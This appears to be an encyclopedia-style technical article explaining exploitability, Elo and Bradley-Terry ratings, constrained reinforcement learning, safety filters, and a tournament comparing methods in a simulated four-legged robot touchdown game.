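# Exploitability and Elo ratings as measures of safe reinforcement learning agents in competitive games

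## What exploitability and Elo ratings measure

Exploitability and Elo ratings both measure how well an agent plays a competitive game. Exploitability is the amount an agent stands to lose, compared with perfect play, against the opponent that does it the most harm. It comes from game theory and is a standard measure of quality for poker programs. An Elo rating scores a player's strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and chess federations still publish such ratings.

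Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used exploitability and Elo ratings in *Turning Safety into Competence* to compare four-legged robots that had to beat an opponent without falling or colliding. The comparison tested safe reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward while keeping its violations of stated safety rules low.

### Policies, games and best responses

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Current policies are usually neural networks that take in what the agent observes (such as the positions and speeds of two robots, or the picture on a game screen) and output an action. A policy may instead output probabilities, which are used to pick the action at random. In many games an agent needs this randomness to play well, because an opponent can easily beat a predictable player.

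The setting is a zero-sum Markov game, a two-player game with multiple steps. At each step both players act, each collects a reward, and the game moves to a new situation. The two rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. "Markov" means that the chances of each new situation depend only on the present one and the two actions. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a set of video fighting games for testing such agents, gives +1 to the winner of a round and −1 to the loser. A player's payoff is the total reward it can expect over the whole game. Some authors, including Wu and colleagues, give later rewards less weight. Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest example, with one step and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

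When one player's policy is fixed, the other player no longer faces a rival who adapts and can treat the fixed player as part of the environment. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the game then becomes a single-agent problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can try to solve. The best response to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it, but that policy may do badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper is the best response to always playing rock, but it loses every game to always playing scissors.

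A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with probability one third. The game value is the payoff that a player secures when both sides play perfectly. A zero-sum game has a single such value under standard conditions because, if the players may randomise, a player can secure the same payoff whether it has to announce its policy first or can respond to its opponent's. An equilibrium policy guarantees its owner at least the game value against every opponent. In a symmetric win-or-lose game scored +1 and −1, the value is zero because neither side starts with an advantage.

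### The exploitability formula

Write J(π, σ) for the payoff that policy π earns against an opponent's policy σ, and v for the game value from the point of view of the player who uses π. Then

exploitability(π) = v − min J(π, σ),

where the minimum runs over every policy σ that the opponent could possibly play. The minimum is what π earns against its best response, so exploitability is the shortfall between perfect play and the worst case. It cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when no opponent can do better than the game value. Wu and colleagues define it this way for their robots, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, do the same for card games.

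If a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, we can find a best response by checking only three opponents: one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper, and one who always plays scissors. An opponent who mixes moves earns a weighted average of what these three earn, so it cannot do better than the best of them.

| Opponent | Result against rock (half of games) | Result against paper (a quarter) | Result against scissors (a quarter) | Opponent's average gain |
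|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Constant paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Constant scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response to the rock-lover is to always play paper. The rock-lover loses an average of 0.25 per game against this strategy, and the value of the game is 0, so the rock-lover's exploitability is 0.25.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the entire tree of possible play, which Timbers and colleagues describe as intractable for Go or for poker without betting limits. For large games, researchers therefore use one of two substitutes. They may train an attacker against the frozen policy (the victim) and report what the attacker gains. Or they may take a fixed list of agents they have already trained and report the largest gain any of them makes. Wu and colleagues used this second measure, called pool exploitability.

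The same example shows that a pool can be badly misleading. Suppose it holds only constant rock and constant scissors. Constant rock breaks even against the rock-lover and constant scissors loses to it, so the largest gain in the pool, and therefore pool exploitability, is 0, as it would be for a perfect player. True exploitability is 0.25, which the pool misses because it lacks paper. With exact payoffs, a pool can underestimate exploitability but not overestimate it, because the largest gain among some opponents cannot exceed the largest gain among all of them. The same holds for a trained attacker, which may fail to find the best response but cannot improve on it. With a limited number of games, chance can make the measured figure higher than the true one, especially when researchers report the largest of several noisy results. A high figure from either substitute is therefore good evidence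 of a weakness, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Even an agent's exact exploitability does not measure how hard the agent is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one particularly clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their worst opponent, so both are maximally exploitable, but the first is plainly the better chess player. They suggest also recording how hard the winning line was to learn, for instance by the amount of training the attacker needed.

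### Conventions and how to convert between them

Published figures do not share one scale, and anyone who compares them without converting can be wrong by a factor of four.

Authors score games differently. Some use net payoff, which is wins minus losses, divided by games played, and runs from −1 to +1. For match results, this is also called the net win rate. Others give 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, as Timbers and colleagues do in chess and Go, or report the attacker's win rate. If s is the attacker's average score on the scale from 0 to 1, its net payoff is 2s − 1. In a symmetric game, a score of 0.5 therefore means zero exploitability, a score of 0.75 means an exploitability of 0.5, and a score of 1 means that the attacker always wins.

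Constant paper wins half of its games against the rock-lover, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. Its win rate of 0.5 looks like parity because the win rate leaves out draws. Counting each draw as half a win gives a score of 0.625, and 2 × 0.625 − 1 gives the 0.25 from before.

Li and colleagues describe exploitability both as the value that the best response earns and as the gap between that value and the equilibrium value. These are the same in a symmetric game scored +1 and −1, because the equilibrium value is zero. If the game is scored from 0 to 1 instead, the equilibrium value is 0.5, so the best response to a perfect player earns 0.5 even though the gap is 0.

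An exploitability figure may describe one policy or a pair. Game theorists often assess a pair, with one policy for each side, and add up the two players' gaps. This sum is usually called NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a widely used software library for research on games, reserves "exploitability" for half of NashConv, the average over the two players. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also takes the average, but *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the sum itself "exploitability". When both players use the same policy in a symmetric game, the average equals that policy's exploitability, which is why *StratFormer* (2026) divides NashConv by two to get a figure per player. When the two policies differ, the sum or average alone doesn't show which one is weak.

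Summing the exploitabilities of the two sides' policies removes the need to know the game value. In an asymmetric game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, that value is not zero and is usually unknown. Suppose the attacker wins 70% of games under perfect play, with no draws, so the game value is +0.4. An attacking policy that wins only 45% against its worst opponent earns −0.1, so its exploitability is 0.5. A defending policy that loses 80% of games to the best possible attacker earns −0.6, so its exploitability is 0.2. Calculating either exploitability requires the game value, but their sum, 0.7, can also be found by adding the two best responses' earnings, 0.1 and 0.6. Timbers and colleagues show that this holds in general, because the game value is added in one exploitability and subtracted in the other. Wu and colleagues wanted a figure for each policy, so they reported exploitability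 only for the symmetric version of their game, where the value is known to be zero.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the two players' payoffs add up to 1, so exploitability is calculated by subtracting 1 from the best responses' combined earnings and then halving the result. *OpenSpiel* includes this correction in its formula. Poker also has its own units, such as thousandths of a blind (the forced opening bet) per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on repeating published experiments, had to convert results given as exploitability or NashConv, sometimes in these poker units, to a common measure.

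For the rock-lover, with both players using its policy, the conventions compare as follows.

| Convention | Perfect play | Rock-lover | To obtain net exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net payoff of the best response | 0 | 0.25 | leave as it is |
| Best response's score, draws counted as half | 0.5 | 0.625 | double it and subtract 1 |
| Gap on the scale from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.125 | double it |
| Sum over both players, net payoffs | 0 | 0.5 | halve it |
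| Average over both players, net payoffs | 0 | 0.25 | leave as it is |

From here on, exploitability without further comment means the net figure for a single policy.

### Elo ratings, game by game

An Elo rating starts from match results and needs neither a game value nor a best response. If D is the number of points by which player A's rating exceeds player B's, then A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

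E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings predict a score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 0.64, 200 points about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. The 400 in the formula is a choice of unit, which makes each additional 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten.

Chess organisations update a player's rating after each game by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the steps. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 and 32 as the values of K that reproduce Elo's own updates. Suppose A is rated 1600, B is rated 1400, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, A loses about 24 points and B gains them, which leaves A near 1576 and B near 1424, and A's expected score in the next game drops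 to about 0.70. The upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result because the gap between the actual and expected scores is about three times as large.

This method suits people, whose strength changes over the years, but it suits frozen policies less well because the order of the games affects the final ratings. If two players start at 1500 and each beats the other once, the first to win ends at about 1498.5 and the second at about 1501.5. Their records are identical, so this small difference comes only from the order of the games.

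### Fitting all results at once

Alternatively, one can wait until the tournament is over and use maximum likelihood to choose the ratings that make the whole set of results most probable. This fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is older than Elo's system. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each player a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting strength equal to 10^(rating/400) gives the Elo formula.

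A computer finds the ratings by minimising a penalty, summed over all games, that is larger when the ratings made the results less likely. A game with score S and expected score E adds −S log E − (1 − S) log(1 − E) to the total. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) call this procedure BatchElo in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. Raising a player's rating slightly lowers the penalty for a single game in proportion to S − E, so each chess update is a small gradient descent step on the penalty for the latest game.

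When no small change in the ratings improves the fit, the differences S − E between actual and expected scores sum to zero for each agent, so each agent's expected total score equals its actual total. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that only the fitted ratings meet this condition. For a fixed schedule, the ratings therefore depend only on the agents' total scores.

For example, suppose three agents play 30 games per pairing. A beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10 and A beats C 24–6, so the totals are 44, 30 and 16 wins. Strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 fit these results exactly, which puts A about 120 points above B and B about 120 above C. If instead A beats B 30–0, B beats C 30–0 and C beats A 16–14, the totals are the same, so the ratings are too. They still predict that A will win 24 of its 30 games against C, although C won 16 of them.

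The rule about totals also implies that ratings rank agents exactly as win rates do when every agent plays every other the same number of times. If A's rating is higher than B's, A has a higher expected score against each opponent they share and is expected to outscore B in their own games, so its expected total is higher. Expected totals equal actual totals, so A must have won more. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* mentions this as a familiar result. If a table lists both average win rates and Elo ratings from one such tournament, the two columns are therefore not independent evidence about the ranking. Ratings add more information when schedules are unequal, because the fit adjusts for the strength of each agent's opponents.

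An agent that wins every game has no finite Elo rating, because a higher rating would always fit its record slightly better. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite ratings: however the players are split into two groups, each group must include someone who has beaten someone in the other. Ratings are also affected by noise in the game results. Rowland and colleagues prove a bound on the number of games needed to make the fitted totals reliable. For nine agents, the bound is roughly 1,200 games per pairing for 95% confidence that each agent's predicted scores, summed over its opponents, are within half a point of the total that exact results would give. The bound is conservative, so fewer games may well be enough.

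### What a rating leaves open

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. The formula depends only on D, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions. Balduzzi and colleagues fix the scale by making the ratings sum to zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses a better reference point for the board game Hex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine cells, and fixes its rating at zero. Few games have such a reference point. Without one, a rating of 139 in one tournament can't be compared with a rating of 139 in another unless the two tournaments share players.

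A perfect player in the pool fixes the zero point of the ratings, but the ratings still don't measure exploitability. Consider a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, and everyone meets everyone equally often. Each player wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three have the same Elo rating. The ratings therefore predict a score of 0.5 in matches whose outcome is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues use this case to show that ratings can lose all predictive power when results form a cycle. Each of the three players also has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Now add a fourth player who chooses each move with probability 1/3. It averages a score of 0.5 against each of the others, so in the long run it has the same rating as they do, but its exploitability is 0. The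 two measures differ because a rating averages a player's results over the pool, while exploitability depends only on how the player does against the worst opponent the rules allow.

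## Why safe learning methods are compared by contests

Researchers usually evaluate a safe reinforcement learning method by the trained agent's average reward and average safety cost, without playing any matches. When the agent has an opponent, both averages depend on who the opponent is. Wu and colleagues instead made safety part of a game's rules, so that an agent that breaks a safety rule loses, and compared training methods by their results in that game.

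### Reward under a safety budget

The two averages come from the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal model of safe reinforcement learning. It works like a Markov game with one player, who collects rewards and also incurs costs, such as 1 for each fall. Let J_r(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), J_c(π) its expected total cost, and b a budget. The problem is to

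maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

With a budget of 0.05 and at most one fall per episode, a policy that falls in one episode out of twenty is just within the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) observe that training often becomes unstable close to this limit. Their method applies a gradually increasing penalty to keep the agent away from it.

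Wu and colleagues used four common training methods as baselines. The simplest, a reward penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation and otherwise trains as usual. The designer has to guess the right amount. Suppose a sharp turn raises a robot's chance of scoring a point by 0.3 and its chance of falling by 0.2. With a penalty of 1 per fall, the turn is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the robot learns to make it. Raising the penalty to 2 changes the value to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the robot learns to avoid the turn.

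Early termination ends the training episode as soon as the agent violates a rule. The agent receives no explicit penalty, but it loses the rewards it would have collected later. This deterrent is only as large as those rewards, so it is weak near the end of an episode or when the agent is likely to do badly anyway.

PPO-Lagrangian replaces the fixed penalty with one that adapts. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Here it maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b), where the multiplier λ is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

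λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − b)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the budget is 0.05, the measured cost is 0.25 and η is 1, then λ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget and falls once the cost drops below it. Because λ responds to violations that have already happened, the agent can overshoot the budget before the price catches up.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the budget constraint into each update instead. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then looks for the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. If the policy is already over budget, CPO can take a step that mainly lowers the cost. The estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so CPO enforces the budget only approximately.

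### What an opponent does to the budget

Even with no opponent, a budget on average cost can allow disasters. Suppose a light bump costs 1, a crash that destroys the robot costs 100, and the budget is 1 per episode. An agent meets the budget if it bumps something once every episode, but also if it destroys the robot once every hundred episodes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the constrained model because it can permit such rare but catastrophic failures.

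When there is an opponent, the expected cost J_c(π, σ) also depends on the opponent's policy σ. Suppose a robot falls in 40% of the episodes in which it has to turn sharply and never falls otherwise. If its training opponents force a sharp turn in one episode out of twenty, its average cost is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, within a budget of 0.05. If a new opponent feints and forces a sharp turn in every episode, the average cost rises to 0.4, eight times the budget, although the robot's policy hasn't changed.

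One remedy is to require agents to stay within their safety budget even against the worst opponent. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) presents an algorithm that does this by treating outside disturbances as the actions of a hostile policy, and claims to be the first study of safety constraints in that setting. *TCRL* (2026) trains agents against attacks whose disturbances are linked over time. Across four tasks, it reports cutting safety cost under such attacks by a factor of up to 190.77 and raising reward by a factor of up to 1.34.

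This kind of work keeps reward and cost separate, which makes agents hard to rank, since one may earn more reward while another violates fewer rules. The opponent that makes a robot fall most often may not be the one that wins the most races against it, so the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost may come from different matches. Researchers need a single payoff to find a single worst opponent. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) has one because it models a driving agent and an adversary that generates hostile trajectories as players in a zero-sum Markov game.

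### Making a violation a loss

Wu and colleagues count safety violations as defeats, which gives them a single payoff. They call the result a safety-critical Markov game. In their main example, two four-legged robots race to each other's end of a small field.

Each robot has a safety margin, a number that turns negative when the robot violates a rule. The margin is the smaller of two measures. One is how close the robot is to hitting the ground or leaving the field, and the other is its distance from the opponent. The game ends as soon as either robot's margin is negative.

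A fault rule then assigns fault to exactly one robot. If only one robot has violated its margin, that robot is at fault. In a collision, both robots have violated their margins, and the one that was moving faster towards the other is at fault. The robot at fault loses and its opponent wins.

The proof that this game is zero-sum replaces all situations that involve a violation with two permanent end states, "player 1 has won" and "player 1 has lost". Player 1 receives +ρ in the first and −ρ in the second, where ρ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and player 2 receives the opposite. The fault rule must assign fault to exactly one player. If both robots lost after a collision, each would receive −ρ, and the rewards would add up to −2ρ instead of zero. Because the game is zero-sum, it has a value under the standard conditions. Exploitability then has its usual meaning, and falls,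 collisions and lost races all count towards it.

The fault rule affects which tactics succeed. If a robot runs straight towards its opponent's side of the field and the opponent steps sideways into its path, the runner is at fault, because the sideways step adds almost nothing to the opponent's speed towards the runner. An opponent trained to exploit the runner could learn to cause such collisions. The runner's exploitability would then depend partly on the fault rule.

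Counting violations as ordinary defeats also hides why an agent lost. Suppose two robots each win 60 games out of 100 against the same opponent. One loses 40 races without ever falling, while the other loses 40 times because it falls. Both have a net win rate of 0.2, and these games affect their Elo ratings and exploitability in the same way. Their safe rates (the share of games in which the robot commits no violation) are 100% and 60%. Wu and colleagues report the safe rate separately, which shows such differences.

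The game can even reward dangerous play. Suppose a cautious robot wins 55 of 100 races and loses 45 without ever falling, for a net win rate of 0.1. If it lunges for the line instead, it wins 70 and loses the other 30 by falling, for a net win rate of 0.4. A method that maximises the payoff will choose the lunge, and an equilibrium policy may include it too, so a policy can have zero exploitability and still fall often.

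In theory, the designer can discourage the lunge by penalizing a fall more than a lost race. If the penalty is 3 for a fall and 1 for a lost race, the lunge is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and cautious play is better. But Wu and colleagues calculate measured exploitability and Elo ratings from wins and losses alone, so a fall counts as just one lost game in those figures.

### How other contests count violations

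The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge, described in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024), used a more lenient rule. Teams submitted agents to control a simulated industrial robot arm with seven joints. The organisers divided each 15-minute match into 90 stretches and penalised unsafe behaviour in each. An agent received 3 penalty points if its mallet left the permitted area or height, 2 if a joint exceeded its position limit, 1 if a joint moved too fast, and between 0.5 and 2 if the agent computed its actions too slowly.

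An agent with more than 135 penalty points in a match counted as "non-deployable". According to the official rules in *Challenge Details*, such an agent lost the match whatever the score, unless both agents exceeded the limit, in which case the match was a draw. A win earned 3 points in the ranking and a draw earned 1.

The penalty rule changed the outcome of 13 of the 36 matches. In nine, the side with the lower score won, and in the other four, the sides drew despite having different scores. The table compares the points teams received with the points they would have received if only the score had counted.

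| Team | Points received | Points by score alone | Total penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 33 | 33 | 744 |
| SpaceR | 21 | 15 | 859 |
| Air-HocKIT | 20 | 27 | 1,425 |
| AJoy | 15 | 0 | 396.5 |
| RL3_polimi | 11 | 6 | 1,669 |
| GXU-LIPE | 3 | 15 | 3,752 |
| CONFIRMTEAM (second round only) | 1 | 12 | 2,186 |

AJoy scored fewer goals than its opponent in all eleven of its matches, but it won five of them, including one that ended 2–57, because its opponents in those matches exceeded the penalty limit. GXU-LIPE scored 92 goals and conceded 49, but it won no matches because it exceeded the limit in every one. An Elo rating fitted to the official results would place AJoy above GXU-LIPE, even though GXU-LIPE had outscored it 30–4 and 41–0. The rating would mostly measure which agents had stayed under the limit.

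Penalty points didn't affect the result of a match unless an agent exceeded the limit. AiRLIHockey collected almost twice as many as AJoy, but neither exceeded 135 in any match, so the score decided both matches between them. The limit works like the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, except that it applies to each match separately, so an agent can't make up for one very unsafe match with several safe ones. If both agents exceeded the limit, the match was a draw, so the challenge didn't need a rule for blaming only one of them. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the results of such a match still add up to zero.

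In the qualifying round, which consisted of separate exercises, the organisers ranked teams by safety class first, then by success within each class. One team with an overall success score of 9.5 and no penalty points ranked above RL3_polimi, which had a success score of 41.0 and 920 penalty points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents trained with penalties can behave safely in familiar situations but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. This supports the worry that agents that stay within a safety budget in training may exceed it later. It is less direct evidence about the effect of opponents, because the organisers also added disturbances, noise and gaps in puck tracking to the simulator.

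Some contests don't penalise certain safety problems. In the matches between a robot and human players in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), nobody scored when the robot went into a protective stop, so the stops don't appear in its results. Under this rule, a robot could gain by stopping whenever it was about to lose a point.

### Safety filters

In each of the four baselines, a single policy must learn both to win and to stay safe. Wu and colleagues separate the two tasks with a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to a violation. They train the filter first, then train the policy with the filter in place.

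The filter must account for more than the next moment. A robot that runs at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If it is running straight at the edge of the field at that speed and is 0.4 metres away, it hasn't broken a rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore needs the safe set, which contains every situation from which the robot can avoid violations indefinitely. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot inside this set, whatever any opponent does.

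Everywhere in the safe set, a perfect filter lets the robot carry out only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. A filter that always made the robot stand still might prevent every unsafe action, but the robot would never win a race.

Oh and colleagues describe three main ways to build a filter. Predictive filters simulate or plan the robot's future motion at each step. Filters based on control barrier functions slow the robot down smoothly as it approaches the edge of a known safe set. Reachability methods calculate the largest possible safe set in advance. The exact calculation becomes impractical when more than about six continuous numbers describe the situation, and each robot in the touchdown game observes 62. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the safe set, so their filters are not guaranteed to be perfect.

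### What a perfect filter costs a single agent

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter can take choices away from a single agent without reducing the reward it can earn safely. If the agent learns the best policy with the filter in place and keeps the same filter afterwards, it earns as much as the best policy that never violates a safety rule. The proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards and the behaviour of the environment don't change over time.

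The argument begins with the actions that the agent can actually carry out. Whatever it proposes, the filter only lets a safe action through. The agent can also carry out any safe action it likes by proposing it, because the filter leaves it unchanged. Choosing freely among all proposals therefore comes to the same thing as choosing among the safe actions. In both cases, the highest total reward V(s) that the agent can expect from situation s satisfies the same equation,

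V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where the maximum (strictly, the least upper bound) runs over the safe actions a, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, E averages over what that situation may be, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This equation has only one bounded solution, so the highest total reward is the same with the filter as it is for the best safe policy. The result also covers imperfect learning. If a policy falls short of the best filtered policy by at most some small amount, it falls short of the best safe policy by no more than that amount.

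The theorem's comparison is with policies that are always safe. In the earlier example, a perfect filter would rule out the lunge and leave the robot with cautious play, so its net win rate would be 0.1 instead of 0.4. This drop doesn't count as a loss under the theorem, because no safe policy can lunge.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal without touching pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. One version of the filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then trying to stop safely. Across five training runs with different random seeds, this version had no violations in training, and its final reward matched or exceeded those of CPO and early termination. Another version, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than either baseline. Stopping works well as a fallback here because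 the pillars and walls don't move, but a robot that stops in front of a moving opponent may still be hit.

### Perfect filters in a game

Wu and colleagues extend the result to two players. They prove that if both robots have perfect filters and their policies form a Nash equilibrium of the game played with those filters, the resulting behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. Each robot's exploitability is then zero as long as its opponent plays safely.

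If one robot could gain by switching to a different safe policy, it could make the same switch with its filter on and gain just as much, because a perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged. But neither robot can gain by switching at an equilibrium of the filtered game, so no such policy exists.

This argument fails if the filter is too strict. If it blocks a sharp turn that is in fact safe, neither robot makes that turn in training, so neither learns to defend against it, and a safe opponent with a better filter may be able to win with it. A filter that is too permissive lets through violations that lose games outright. In Wu and colleagues' symmetric tournament, robots trained with the learned filter still violated a safety rule in about one game in ten. The air hockey organisers had similar trouble when they added a safety layer to the real robots. Liu and colleagues report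 that the layer could correct small errors but not large ones or fast vertical movements, mainly because of the robot's physical limits. Wu and colleagues do not establish how much exploitability an imperfect filter or an imperfectly trained policy can add.

The theorem also covers only starting positions from which each robot can avoid every violation, whatever its opponent does. A collision violates both robots' margins, even though only one of them is at fault under the fault rule. On a small field, a fast opponent that doesn't avoid collisions might leave few or no such starting positions.

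The most restrictive condition is that the opponent must play safely. Suppose an opponent without a filter uses the lunge from the earlier example, reaching the line first in 70 of 100 games and falling in the other 30. The filtered robot's net win rate is −0.4. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and the robot's exploitability is therefore at least 0.4 when any opponent is allowed, although it may be zero when only safe opponents are.

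Guarantees in other adversarial training work have similar limits. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single language model through self-play, in which it alternates between attacker and defender. The defender has to respond safely to the attacker's prompts. At an equilibrium, the defender is safe against any attacker in a permitted class, whose members must follow a set format and still be able to write harmless prompts, but the result doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. The convergence proof in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* assumes an idealised game and limits how far the adversary can depart from a reference behaviour.

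Wu and colleagues included robots without filters in their tournament. The theorem does not cover how well a filtered robot will do against these opponents, so the only way to find out is to play the matches.

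## The robot touchdown game: nine methods in one tournament

Wu and colleagues entered nine methods in a simulated tournament of their touchdown game, in which two four-legged robots race to each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Their own method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a safety filter and then trains the robot to play with the filter on. The other eight entries are four common methods (early termination, reward penalty, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian), each entered once without the filter and once with it added after training. S2C won 76.5% of its games, and the next best method won 56.0%.

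### Stage one: the filter

The first stage leaves out the race and trains three neural networks together, using an algorithm that Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *MAGICS* (2024). The first network, a fallback policy, controls the robot and is trained only to keep it safe. The second, an adversary, is trained to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. The third, a critic, predicts for any situation and action the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if the adversary acts as harmfully as it can.

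The adversary learns in larger steps than the fallback policy, so it stays close to the best response as the fallback policy changes. Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges locally to a pair of policies that neither side can improve by a small change. A very different adversary might still do more damage, so the filter may be weak against tactics that did not appear in training.

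With perfect training, the critic would reveal the largest margin V(x) that the robot can guarantee from situation x. This margin satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max min V(x′) },

where g(x) is the present margin and x′ is the next situation. The maximum runs over the robot's actions and the minimum after it over the adversary's replies. The robot is in the safe set whenever V(x) is zero or more.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the filter that uses the critic during play. The filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that preserves a fixed fraction of the guaranteed margin, whatever the adversary does. Suppose the robot can guarantee a margin of 20 centimetres and the filter must preserve 90% of it, or 18 centimetres, at the next step. The filter allows an action that leaves 19 centimetres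 but changes one that leaves 15, although 15 is still safe. In the touchdown game, the filter searches for a suitable action in a fixed number of small adjustments and hands control to the fallback policy if it finds none.

A filter like this is stricter than the perfect filter in Wu and colleagues' theorem, which must leave every safe action unchanged. But the stricter design works much better when the critic is only approximately right, because it leaves more room to correct the critic's errors. Oh and colleagues tested both designs on a simulated Unitree Go2, the same model of robot, while a trained adversary pushed it with up to 50 newtons. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A learned filter that intervened only at the last moment raised this to 38%, and the stricter filter raised it to 100%.

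The test favoured the stricter filter in one respect, because the pushes came from the same trained policy that the filter used to predict them. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. In the touchdown game, where the threat is another robot, S2C's safe rate was 90%.

### Stage two: the player

In the second stage, each robot learns to win with its filter in place. The policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty for being corrected. It learns what happens when it proposes each action, including the filter's effect on the outcome.

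The robots learn with independent PPO, in which each robot improves its own policy from its own observations and treats the other robot as part of its surroundings. A robot earns +1 for reaching its line first and −1 if the opponent does. An extra reward for moving well helps it early on, and Wu and colleagues phase this out after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training iterations. Training runs in 8,192 simulations at once. In about 35% of them, the opponent is an earlier version of one of the policies, chosen mostly from those that the learner beats about half the time. Practising against old versions makes a policy less likely to specialise in beating its latest rival.

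All baselines used the same learning algorithm, network design and training schedule. Wu and colleagues also tried additional settings for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but they mention no similar search for the reward-penalty baseline, which is very sensitive to the size of the penalty. The schedules were equal only for the second stage. S2C also benefited from the first stage, which ran 2,048 parallel simulations of attacks on the robot's safety. The filtered baselines received the resulting filter only after they had finished training.

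### Results of the tournament

Wu and colleagues trained each of the nine methods with five random seeds, which gave 45 agents. The nine methods include the baselines both with and without the filter. Each pair of methods played 3,900 games, so each method played 31,200 games and the whole tournament had 140,400.

They also ran a tournament on an asymmetric version of the game, in which an attacker must reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the five seeds, as percentages.

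| Method | Win rate, symmetric | Safe rate, symmetric | Win rate, asymmetric | Safe rate, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 ± 2.0 | 90.0 ± 1.9 | 77.5 ± 2.8 | 87.9 ± 2.4 |
| Early termination | 56.0 ± 8.7 | 84.2 ± 4.4 | 68.1 ± 12.5 | 69.7 ± 18.5 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 ± 11.4 | 75.9 ± 10.8 | 51.4 ± 6.3 | 68.9 ± 8.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 ± 6.6 | 65.3 ± 5.7 | 22.3 ± 2.3 | 46.9 ± 5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 ± 6.3 | 69.1 ± 5.4 | 63.0 ± 12.9 | 67.6 ± 18.2 |
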